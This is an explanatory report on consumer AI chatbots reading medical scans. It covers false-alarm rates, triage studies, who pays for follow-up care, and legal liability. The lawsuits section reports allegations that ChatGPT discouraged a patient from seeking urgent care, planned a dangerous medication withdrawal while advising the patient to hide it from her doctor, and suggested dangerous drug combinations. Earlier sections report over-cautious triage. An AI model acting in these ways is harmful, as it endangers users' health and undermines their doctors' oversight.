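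Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message to the chatbot, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A scan might reduce this problem, because the image contains information that the patient doesn't have to describe.

The other part of the problem, which is more worrying for false alarms, is that people struggled to tell the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, which is barely better. Someone whose chatbot reports one real abnormality and two invented ones on a scan may have just as much trouble telling which is real.

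Bean and colleagues did not find that using chatbots led people to seek more care. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Those using GPT-4o or Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent responses than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These models are now old, and the participants, who were only pretending to be ill, may have reacted more calmly than people who have just read the word "tumour" next to their own scan.

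A second randomized study did use images, asking 2,345 Americans to assess photographs of skin problems together with a short medical history (Practical Dermatology, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). One group could search the web, one saw suggestions from a prototype AI app, and one saw dermatologists' suggestions in the same app. The lead author works for Google, and participants had to imagine that the problem was their own (Lutton, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, 2026).

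| | Web search | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named only a wrong condition (calculated) | 33.3% | 39.5% | 25.6% |

The last row assumes that both published percentages cover all assessments. If they do, the AI suggestions nearly tripled the share of correct answers but also made people somewhat more likely to choose a wrong one, because fewer of them remained undecided. The dermatologists' suggestions raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share of wrong ones.

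Better answers hardly changed what people planned to do. About 60% of the web-search group chose the right next step, and this rose to 63% with the dermatologists' suggestions. The AI suggestions produced no significant improvement. A wrong label from an AI model may therefore lead to less unnecessary care than one might fear, at least when people are judging someone else's skin.

### When the chatbot recommends a doctor

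A chatbot can also lead to more medical care by giving cautious advice about a harmless problem. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT's health feature for this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex or a relative's opinion, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors had independently judged how urgent each case was. These cases, too, described symptoms, not images.

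Most attention went to the emergencies, because ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of them. It told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to hospital at once. For needless care, the other end of the scale matters more. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases. (The paper's abstract gives 35% for these cases, which appears to be the share it got right.)

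Both figures may depend partly on how the models were tested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes experiments with five leading language models on similar questions. For the four cases behind the emergency figure, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to use the original answer format and 50% of the time when they could answer freely. But all the free answers marked as failures recommended care the same day, and 60% of free answers told the patient to check for something that could make the situation more urgent. A single one-letter reply can't include such advice. The experiments dealt with emergencies, so they don't show whether the 65% figure would also change with the answer format.

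Newer models overstated urgency much less often on a different set of questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions from November 2026, asked each of three models 150 times to recommend a level of care. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too much urgency in 5.3% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.7% and Grok 4.1 in 7.3%. A third of the cases were high-risk, which left less room to overstate their urgency. Even if all the excessive recommendations were in the other two-thirds, the rates there would be 8–11%, still far below 65%. The two tests used different cases and different definitions of an acceptable answer, so the difference in rates may overstate how much the models have improved.

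Advice about symptoms is a poor guide to advice about scans in one respect. When a cough gets better, the patient has no reason to keep testing, but a spot on the liver can remain even when the patient feels well, so a cautious chatbot has no obvious point to stop recommending tests.

### What nobody has measured for uploaded scans

Individual cases show that a chatbot can influence people towards more or less medical care. Journalists have described one person who had an MRI for a suspected pituitary tumour (a growth on a gland beneath the brain) after a chatbot interpreted their blood results, and a lymphoma patient who questioned radiotherapy with Claude's help. Like the stories about Grok, these cases do not show how common either outcome is.

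To estimate how many unnecessary tests uploaded scans cause, one would need at least four numbers:

unnecessary tests = healthy people who upload a scan × share who get a false alarm × share of those who tell a doctor × share of those whom the doctor tests.

Only the false alarm rate has been studied much, and researchers measured it on images they had selected themselves. Suppose 1,000 healthy people upload a scan and 20% get a false alarm. If half of those 200 people tell a doctor and the doctor tests half of them, 50 people have an unnecessary test. If only a tenth tell a doctor and the doctor tests a fifth of them, four people do. These percentages are invented, but no published research rules out either result. How often doctors would order a test is especially hard to guess, because a radiologist's report gives them a reason to refuse, but a patient's request may still persuade some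 of them.

The calculation also leaves out the care that people avoid. A chatbot may correctly explain that a worrying phrase in a report describes normal ageing, which spares the patient an appointment. It may also wrongly reassure someone with cancer. Nobody has counted how often either happens after someone uploads a scan, or how many of the additional tests find a disease that the radiologist missed. Existing medical records would probably not help much, because a doctor who orders a scan has little reason to record that the patient asked a chatbot first.

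## Who pays for a false alarm or a missed disease?

The company that supplies an AI reading or sells a scan usually pays nothing for the follow-up. In the United States, patients often pay for the first tests themselves, and insurers pay most of the larger bills. In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service (NHS) pays for most follow-up. If a reading misses a disease, the patient bears most of the harm in both countries.

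### What the user pays

A chatbot will often read an image for free, while a whole-body MRI can cost thousands of dollars. MedCity News reports prices starting at about $1,299 at SimonMed and ranging from $899 to $3,999 at Ezra. Health insurance rarely covers these scans, but Prenuvo lets American customers pay in instalments through a lender.

*A Just Standard* reports that many UK Biobank volunteers with a finding said it had harmed their finances, insurance, work or daily activities. Most of these people did not have serious disease, which was also true of people with a finding in general. Kierans and colleagues tell their own customers that a finding may lead a life insurer to charge more or refuse cover. A chatbot's alarm is unlikely to have that effect unless a doctor records or investigates it.

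Patients who upload health data to a chatbot also waive the protections of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, according to Brad Malin of Vanderbilt University in a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Becker's Hospital Review.

### What the follow-up costs

The best evidence on insurers' costs comes from the same German project that found more biopsies after whole-body MRI. *Effects of whole-body MRI on outpatient health service costs* (Schmidt, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2022) compared insurance claims for 2,969 people who had the scan and 2,050 who did not. The project paid for the scans, so the claims show only the costs that came afterwards.

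Over two years, outpatient care cost about €295 (11.6%) more per person scanned, with a 95% confidence interval of €134 to €456. Most of the increase came from specialist visits and imaging, and it was larger in the second year than in the first. If the whole increase came from the 32% of people who learned of a finding, it averaged about €920 for each of them. The claims data didn't include hospital stays or medication, so the full cost was probably higher. Because people chose whether to have the scan, some differences between the groups may remain despite the researchers' adjustments.

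Costs also rose among people whose scan produced no reported finding. Kierans and colleagues take this as a sign that the scan itself leads to more medical care. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the rise to the blood tests and other examinations that everyone in the project also had, since some of those results needed follow-up. Costs rose among people who had no scan too, which supports their explanation.

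Individual bills vary widely. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* (Ritter, Sabev and colleagues, 2025) studied 229 Swiss volunteers who had an abdominal CT scan. Radiologists advised follow-up for 36 of them, and the researchers could confirm that 15 had it. Follow-up care for those 15 cost 44,988 Swiss francs in total (about $51,000), an average of 197 francs per person scanned.

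The median bill was 771 francs, but one patient's care cost 35,208 francs, 78% of the total, because surgeons removed a liver growth that proved harmless. Two other patients had kidney stones removed, so not all of the total spending was on false alarms.

### What American insurance covers

American law requires most health plans to cover certain recommended screening tests at no charge, but patients may have to pay for tests that follow an abnormal result. KFF Health News' *Preventive Care May Be Free* describes Van Vorhis, a retired lawyer whose home stool test came back positive. A colonoscopy found only a few benign polyps, and he owed $7,000. Federal rules later made colonoscopies after a positive stool test free for people with commercial insurance. Neither a whole-body MRI nor a chatbot reading is a recommended screening test, so insurers would normally treat any follow-up as ordinary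 diagnostic care.

For ordinary care, many patients must spend a set amount each year, called a *deductible*, before their insurer contributes. The average is $1,955 for a single worker in a plan that has one, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). A patient who has had little other care that year may therefore pay the full price of a scan. In one case reported by KFF Health News (2026), the insurer paid $13.90 towards a $1,205 breast MRI and the patient owed the remaining $1,191.10.

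Once a patient has met the deductible, the insurer pays most of the cost of follow-up and recovers it through everyone's premiums. In 2026, the average premium for family coverage through an employer reached $28,303, of which workers paid $7,471 directly. People who never bought a scan therefore help pay for follow-up after other people's scans. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University, told MedCity News that this is why buying a scan is not just a matter of personal choice.

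### What the NHS covers

Official guidance is that the NHS should never subsidise private care. The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors, applied this to screening in its *Screening position statement* (2019), which said companies that sell unapproved screening must organise and pay for the follow-up. But the college's chair at the time, Helen Stokes-Lampard, told Pulse that most of these companies had no legal responsibility to do so.

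Guidance from the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, allows GPs to decline to arrange tests for a private company if they lack the knowledge or capacity to handle the results (*General practice responsibility in responding to private healthcare*, 2023). They may order the tests if they consider them clinically appropriate. Patients can also transfer from private to NHS care, taking the place on the waiting list they would have had if they had first seen an NHS doctor.

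In practice, the NHS often pays for follow-up after private screening. The RCGP cites a 2018 poll of 500 doctors, 91% of whom had seen a patient at an NHS appointment to discuss private screening results. They said the NHS then provided further care, such as a blood test or a scan, 75% of the time. The poll recruited doctors through social media, and those annoyed by private screening were probably more likely to answer.

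These rules do not fit chatbots well. GPs can adapt RCGP's *Letter to private provider offering non approved screening tests* (2020) to remind a screening company of its responsibilities. After a chatbot reading, there is no screening company to write to, and the GP must decide whether the worried patient needs a test.

### Doctors and people waiting for scans

Following up an alarm takes clinicians' time. An American doctor can usually bill for the visit, but a British GP practice is paid mostly by the number of patients it has, so an extra appointment brings in little or no money.

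Doctors seldom dismiss AI readings outright. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026) describes a Fudan University survey of Chinese doctors. When an AI model's answer differed from theirs, 48% said they discussed it further with the patient and 20% explained the difference in detail, while fewer than 3% rejected it outright. About 73% worried that AI would add to patients' misunderstanding or anxiety. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 75 doctors.

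Follow-up scans also take appointments from other patients. Manjiri Dighe, a radiologist at the University of Washington, told RSNA that people having follow-up scans after a whole-body MRI may take slots from patients who urgently need a scan for cancer treatment. Otis Brawley of Johns Hopkins University told MedCity News that poor patients are the ones who get pushed out.

The problem is worse where radiologists are scarce. Scotland is short of 132 radiologists, a quarter of the number it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. No study has measured how much longer patients wait because of consumer AI readings.

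### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 healthy people upload a scan to a chatbot. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen to fall between the two extreme cases in the previous section. The prices of a visit and a scan are averages from the Swiss study, converted to dollars. Ritter and colleagues do not give a separate price for a biopsy, so the $1,500 biopsy price is also an assumption.

| Step | Assumed share | People | Cost each | Total |
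|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a false alarm | 20% of uploaders | 200 | – | – |
| See a doctor | 25% of those | 50 | $134 | $6,700 |
| Have a further scan | 40% of those | 20 | $326 | $6,500 |
| Have a biopsy | 10% of those | 2 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| All follow-up | | | | $16,200 |

This is about $16 per uploader, far less than the $300 per person that Kierans and colleagues assume for follow-up after a whole-body MRI. It is lower mainly because three-quarters of the people with a false alarm in this example never mention it to a doctor.

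The next table shows each payer's share of the $16,200, assuming that Americans who have met their deductible pay a fifth of any further costs.

| Payer | US, deductible not met | US, deductible met | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $16,200 | $3,200 | $0 |
| Insurer, and through it other members | Almost $0 | $13,000 | $0 |
| NHS | $0 | $0 | $16,200 |
| AI company | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first column, the insurer pays almost nothing even for the two people who have a biopsy, because each person's visit, scan and biopsy cost $1,960 in total, $5 more than the average deductible. American prices are often higher than Swiss ones. If each scan cost $1,205, like the breast MRI above, the total would be $33,800.

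The table doesn't include the users' time. If each of the 72 appointments takes three hours and an hour is worth $30, users also lose about $6,500 worth of time, even in the UK, where the care is free.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (20%) | 9% | $7,300 | 31% | $25,100 |
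| Share who see a doctor (25%) | 5% | $3,200 | 60% | $38,900 |
| Share of those who have a scan (40%) | 10% | $9,100 | 78% | $25,300 |
| Share of those who have a biopsy (10%) | 2% | $13,800 | 22% | $19,800 |
| Cost of the biopsy or other procedure ($1,500) | $500 | $14,200 | $9,800 | $32,800 |

The false-alarm rates are for the newest general-purpose models on single images. About 60% of the worrying MRI findings in Prescan's customers led to a consultation, and 78% of UK Biobank volunteers whose finding turned out not to be serious had another scan. The biopsy range comes from studies of whole-body MRI, and $9,800 is roughly the average cost of the four procedures in the Swiss study. The other low values are guesses.

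The share who see a doctor matters most because it is the least certain, although halving it would save the same amount as halving the false-alarm rate. The total is about $750 with every assumption at its low value and about $385,000 with every assumption at its high value. One operation like the Swiss patient's liver surgery would add almost $40,000, more than twice the original total.

The example also shows roughly how many scan appointments might be lost. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care announced in *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (November 2026) that new scanners and AI were helping the NHS deliver a million extra scans a year. At 20 follow-up scans per 1,000 uploads, 50 million uploads a year would use up that capacity. If 60% of people with an alarm saw a doctor and 78% of those had a scan, about 11 million uploads would be enough.

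### When the reading misses a disease

A missed disease harms patients much more than insurers, but it also costs insurers money. In a study of Americans diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010, cited by KFF Health News, the first year of care cost an average of just over $82,000 for stage 1 or 2 cancer and almost $130,000 for stage 3. If a false all-clear delays diagnosis from stage 1 or 2 to stage 3, the insurer may therefore pay about $48,000 more in the first year.

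The patient may lose years of life. Kierans and colleagues use an estimate that finding a cancer at an earlier stage adds an average of 3.83 years of healthy life. American economists often value such a year at $100,000, which puts the patient's loss at about $383,000, eight times the insurer's extra cost. The 3.83-year estimate comes from research on blood tests for cancer, and Kierans and colleagues think it is too generous for whole-body MRI.

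This is also the best argument for consumer AI readings. If false alarms cost $16 per upload, finding one cancer early enough to gain 3.83 healthy years would offset the cost of the false alarms from about 24,000 uploads. An AI model that corrected even a few radiologists' errors might then be worth its false alarms. But the calculation leaves out the cost of treatment, the worry and the overdiagnosed cancers. It also leaves out the people whom the model wrongly reassures, and one such cancer patient in 24,000 uploads could cancel the gain.

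A good reading can also save money by sparing someone an appointment. At $134 a visit, about 120 of the 1,000 uploaders would have to cancel a visit to offset the $16,200. This could happen if many had already planned to see a doctor about a confusing report. In the Dutch skin app trial, however, any avoided visits did not outweigh the extra claims for benign lesions.

### Do sellers have a reason to limit false alarms?

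Critics argue that screening companies have little reason to limit false alarms because someone else pays for the follow-up. Matthew Davenport, who co-wrote the *JAMA* editorial against elective whole-body MRI, told MedCity News that the companies are selling "a willingness to not take responsibility for the downstream complications".

The argument needs one more step, because other people also bear most of the cost of a missed disease. Suppose a seller is deciding whether to report a doubtful spot that has probability *p* of being dangerous. A false alarm costs the seller *F* and a miss costs it *M*. Reporting the spot is cheaper for the seller if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

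*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm costs everyone involved a total of $300 and a miss costs them $30,000, it makes sense to report any spot with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the seller bears only $3 of the cost of a false alarm but $3,000 of the cost of a miss, its threshold is about 0.1%, so it would report spots that are up to ten times less likely to be dangerous. But if it bore 1% of both costs, its threshold would still be about 1%. The seller therefore has a reason to raise too many alarms only if it bears a larger share of the cost of misses than of false alarms. If it bears little of either, the more likely problem is that it spends too little on accuracy.

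Lawsuits probably make misses more expensive for sellers than false alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a judge allowed a lawsuit against Prenuvo over a stroke to proceed, though the company denies the allegations. Tanatarova describes a Florida man who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result. Both cases give companies a reason to be more cautious, which would tend to produce more alarms.

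Sellers can reply that false alarms damage their reputation, and some spend money to limit the harm. At Weill Cornell, nurses explain the findings to customers. Guniganti and Kierans (2026) write in *Reply to Letter to the Editor* that, in their experience, most incidental findings cause neither significant distress nor unnecessary follow-up once explained. This is weaker evidence than a measured rate, partly because they work for the programme.

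Reputation is a weak check on false alarms because customers often cannot tell that an alarm was unnecessary. Almost all the UK Biobank volunteers with a worrying finding were glad to know about it, although most did not have serious disease. A hospital that sells both the scan and the follow-up also has less reason to avoid false alarms because it can earn money from them.

Insurers' contracts are a stronger check when the insurer buys the AI product. The Dutch insurers that offered SkinVision to their members also paid for the dermatology visits that followed, so its false alarms cost them money. One of them helped fund the randomized trial that measured the extra claims. People who choose a chatbot or a whole-body scan themselves have no such buyer acting for them.

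Even so, some AI companies have reduced false alarms without having to pay for follow-up testing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, raised far fewer false alarms than the company's older model without missing more disease. Competition to build more accurate models may have been enough to produce that improvement, but it does not guarantee that a company will choose fewer false alarms when that means missing more disease.

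## Who is legally responsible for a wrong reading?

No court seems to have decided who is liable when a chatbot misreads a scan. A patient can sue a radiologist for malpractice, and the maker of a medical device must satisfy a regulator before selling it. Makers of general-purpose chatbots have mostly avoided both liability and regulation by saying that their products are not meant for diagnosis. Several lawsuits now test that position, but they concern dangerous advice and false reassurance, not false alarms.

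### When is a chatbot a medical device in the United States?

American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. In 2016 Congress exempted some *decision-support software*, which helps clinicians choose a test or treatment. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other medical signals.
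2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

A chatbot that reads a patient's X-ray fails the first and third conditions. If it only explains the radiologist's written report, it meets the first but still fails the third, because its advice goes to a patient. A chatbot that fails the exemption is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

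The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can infer whether a company intends its product for medical use from labels, advertising, the product's design and statements by company representatives. OpenAI's warnings against using ChatGPT for CT scans or diagnosis support the argument that ChatGPT is not a medical device, while Elon Musk's public promise of a diagnosis from Grok weakens the same argument for xAI. Nobody has tested in court whether his posts make Grok a device.

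The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software loosened the rules mainly for products that clinicians use. For example, the agency said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The statute excludes software that analyzes medical images from the decision-support exemption, and guidance cannot change that. The FDA counts photographs taken for a medical purpose, such as pictures of moles, as medical images.

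Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said that month that the agency would not try to police products like ChatGPT that simply provide information. That description fits a chatbot explaining a radiology report better than one making a new diagnosis from the images. Even so, the FDA does not appear to have acted publicly against any general-purpose chatbot for reading scans. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, so a company selling a specialised scan reader to hospitals faces a review that a chatbot reading the same scan avoids.

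### What changes in Europe in December 2026?

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose, judged from labels, instructions and promotional statements. Software intended to inform diagnosis normally needs approval from an independent body, and the requirements are stricter when a wrong decision could do more harm. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because someone uses it for healthcare. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that equipment that records brain activity is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

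The AI Act builds on this classification by treating AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs independent approval. The maker must then manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to August 2028. They don't apply to a chatbot that isn't intended as a medical device. Its maker must still document the underlying model and tell users that they are dealing with AI, but neither duty limits false alarms.

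The new Product Liability Directive could matter more to an injured user, because it applies whether or not the chatbot is a medical device. EU states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes proving either point excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

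Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A wrong reading does not automatically meet that test. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so Gemini 4 Argon's lower false-alarm rate would not be enough to prove that GPT-6 Astra is defective.

Companies may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user has a better argument, because the software itself produced the error and the new directive covers software.

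The directive covers compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for financial loss alone. A patient whose lung collapsed during an unnecessary biopsy might have a claim, while someone who only paid for an unnecessary scan probably would not.

### What are the lawsuits about?

None of the cases below appears to have reached trial, and the companies' liability remains unproven.

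| Case | Alleged error | Was an image involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida man against OpenAI, July 2026 | Discouraged him from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism | He uploaded X-rays, but the alleged errors concern his symptoms |
| Seattle woman's family against OpenAI, October 2026 | Planned a dangerous reduction in epilepsy medication | None reported |
| Iowa against OpenAI, October 2026 | Misled consumers and harmed children | None reported |
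| Family of a man who died of an overdose against OpenAI, May 2026 | Recommended dangerous drug combinations | None reported |
| New York man against Prenuvo, 2024 | Missed a narrowed brain artery before a stroke | Yes, a whole-body MRI |

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT attributed his dizzy spells to a nervous-system disorder and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. In July 2025 he had blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors linked to his immobility.

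Winters had uploaded X-rays with his medical records, but the complaint does not claim that ChatGPT misread them. It does involve a photograph he sent when he was too dizzy to stand, showing how far he was from his chair. ChatGPT explained how to get back to the chair but, according to the complaint, failed to tell him to seek urgent help.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product with inadequate warnings and that OpenAI practises medicine without a licence. If a court agreed with the second claim, California law would presume OpenAI negligent, and the company would have to prove that it took due care. That would also matter for scans, because diagnosing disease from an X-ray is at least as clearly medical as advising someone about dizziness.

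One part of the licensing argument looks weak. The complaint relies partly on a California law that forbids AI products from implying that a licensed human is providing the care. That law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism.

Quartz (2026) reports that Winters also wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI launched the feature that same week. The launch is compatible with the spokesperson's statement if the feature only helps people understand their care, but a jury may find it hard to accept a distinction between explaining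 care and providing it.

The Seattle case concerns Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and feared that her memory and speech problems would make it hard to find a new job. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) says ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule of about 25 days for stopping her seizure medication, then shortened it. It allegedly described her new symptoms as part of recovery and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died in February 2026. Her parents sued in California in October, also alleging unlicensed medical practice, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

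Iowa's action is broader, and false medical advice is only one of its complaints. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of consumer fraud and of failing to provide adequate warnings or restrictions, particularly for children. Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced plans for similar action, and four other states are also suing.

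The overdose case involves many of the same arguments as the Florida one, including defective design and unlicensed practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called such theories untested when earlier plaintiffs accused ChatGPT of practising psychotherapy without a licence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida did let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, but the parties later settled.

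The Prenuvo case is the only one about a misread scan, and it is closer to an ordinary malpractice claim. Sean Clifford alleges that the company's radiologist failed to report a narrowed artery about eight months before his stroke. A judge has allowed the disputed case, mentioned in the previous section, to proceed. There seems to be no comparable lawsuit against a whole-body scan company over a false alarm.

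### Why do missed diseases lead to more lawsuits?

A patient whose cancer was missed can show a court the old scan with the tumour on it, but an overdiagnosed patient has no such evidence and usually believes that treatment saved their life.

The standard of proof makes this difference larger. In an ordinary American or English injury case, the claimant must show that the error more likely than not caused the harm. If surgeons treat 100 people for cancers found by screening, and 20 of those cancers were harmless, each patient can show only a 20% chance that the treatment was needless, so all 100 would lose. If radiologists carelessly missed cancer in 100 other people, and earlier treatment would have saved 60 of them, each patient can show a 60% chance that it would have saved them, so all 100 could win.

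The rule can also work against people with missed cancers. If earlier treatment would have saved only 40 of the 100, all 100 would lose their cases, although some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. Overdiagnosed patients must also show that the doctor was careless. That would be difficult even in South Korea, where most of the additional thyroid cancers were probably harmless, because 90% of patients had surgery.

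False positives are easier to prove than overdiagnosis, but most individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. In the previous section's example, a visit, a scan and a biopsy cost $1,960. A lawyer who takes a third of any award would earn about $650, before paying for expert witnesses. The estimated loss from a late cancer diagnosis was $383,000, which would bring the lawyer about $128,000.

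Regulators can deal with small losses by combining them. In 2017 the blood-testing company Theranos agreed to refund $4.65 million to about 76,000 customers in Arizona, or roughly $61 each. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, that claimed to detect melanoma from photographs. The commission could challenge the claims for lacking adequate evidence, without having to find a user whom the apps had injured. This approach could work against a company that exaggerates how accurately its AI reads scans, but it would not help much if the company made no such claim.

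### Does the threat of lawsuits produce more alarms?

Legal liability probably makes doctors more likely to report doubtful findings, but the effect may be modest. Whang, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *The causes of medical malpractice suits against radiologists in the United States*, found about 15 claims over diagnostic errors per 1,000 radiologists a year. Breast cancer was the diagnosis most often missed. Failure to recommend further tests led to only 0.4 claims per 1,000. A radiologist may therefore be safer reporting a doubtful spot than leaving it out, even without recommending another test.

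Following the guidelines does not always protect a doctor from a lawsuit. In his 2004 essay *Winners and Losers*, Daniel Merenstein says he discussed the pros and cons of a prostate cancer test with a patient, who did not take the test. Another doctor later ordered it without discussing it, and the patient turned out to have incurable cancer. A jury cleared Merenstein but held his training programme liable for $1 million. A patient who had the test and then needless surgery would have found it much harder to win a lawsuit.

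The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from American military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue for malpractice but their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and hospital closures to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, without measurably worse results for patients. The study covered hospital care in general, so the effect on imaging could be larger or smaller.

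Radiologists may also overestimate how much lawsuits influence them. In *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* (2005), Elmore and colleagues surveyed 124 American radiologists who read mammograms. More than half said worries about malpractice had led them to recommend more biopsies. But those who were more worried, or who had faced a claim, did not have significantly higher false-positive rates. This comparison would miss any effect that lawsuits have on all radiologists alike.

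The argument is weaker for AI companies. Lawsuits may make missed disease more expensive for them than false alarms, but false-alarm rates in the October 2026 test differed more than threefold among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell to the American public under the same laws. Differences in the models' skill and training probably affect these rates more than fear of lawsuits does, at least for now.

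A chatbot company can also protect itself without reporting more disease, by making the model decline to read scans or recommend a doctor whatever the scan shows. The current lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to have the model always recommend a doctor, which could protect people with serious illness but also send more healthy people for appointments.

### Can a disclaimer protect the company?

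A disclaimer can help a company argue that its product is not a medical device, or that it warned users of the danger. If someone ignores a clear warning, a court may reduce their compensation. A vague warning gives less protection. The Florida complaint criticises the label "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info" because it does not mention medical advice. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's advice to consult a professional became rarer as Winters used it more. As described earlier, disclaimers on image readings had become less common by 2025.

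Even a clear warning may not excuse a company that could easily have made its product safer. The Florida complaint argues that OpenAI already blocks some requests for copyrighted material and could have used similar technology to end dangerous medical conversations. But recognising a song lyric is much easier than recognising a pulmonary embolism, and blocking every medical conversation would stop useful ones.

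Terms of use can move a dispute from court to private arbitration or limit what a company must pay. OpenAI's American terms, for example, cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Such limits are less reliable when someone is hurt. California courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. British law prevents businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and the new EU directive bars contracts from excluding or limiting the liability it creates.

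### What must a doctor do with an AI reading?

A doctor who sees a patient's AI reading does not become responsible for its accuracy, but must respond with reasonable care. Suppose a chatbot reports a kidney tumour on a CT scan, and the radiologist's report describes a simple cyst in the same place. It is usually enough for the doctor to explain the difference and record the reason for not ordering another scan. If the radiologist's report does not mention the kidney, or the patient has blood in their urine, it may be sensible to ask a radiologist to look again.

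Patients cannot normally force a doctor to order a test. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need not offer alternative treatments that they reasonably consider inappropriate, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. The case was about treatment, but the same reasoning probably applies to a scan that only a chatbot has recommended.

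Ignoring the reading is riskier, because if the patient turns out to have a tumour where the chatbot reported one, the saved conversation is evidence that the doctor had a warning. MDLinx advises doctors to ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot, mainly to find out whether AI has led them to delay care or change their medication. Asking could protect patients, but it would also bring more false alarms to doctors' attention.

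The law may soon become more specific. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would set out when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are responsible for harm from AI errors in medical care.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how jurors might react to a doctor who disagrees with AI. American adults judged a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had not used AI. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI's alarms were false. The study described a hospital's AI system, and real jurors might trust a consumer chatbot less.

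## What reduces false alarms and needless follow-up?

The measures with the best evidence rely on other people, such as a radiologist who can overrule the AI model. Someone using a chatbot alone can ask a narrower question or supply more information. Both helped in some tests, but researchers have hardly tested them with laypeople. Nearly every measure either takes staff time or causes some disease to be missed.

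### Before the scan

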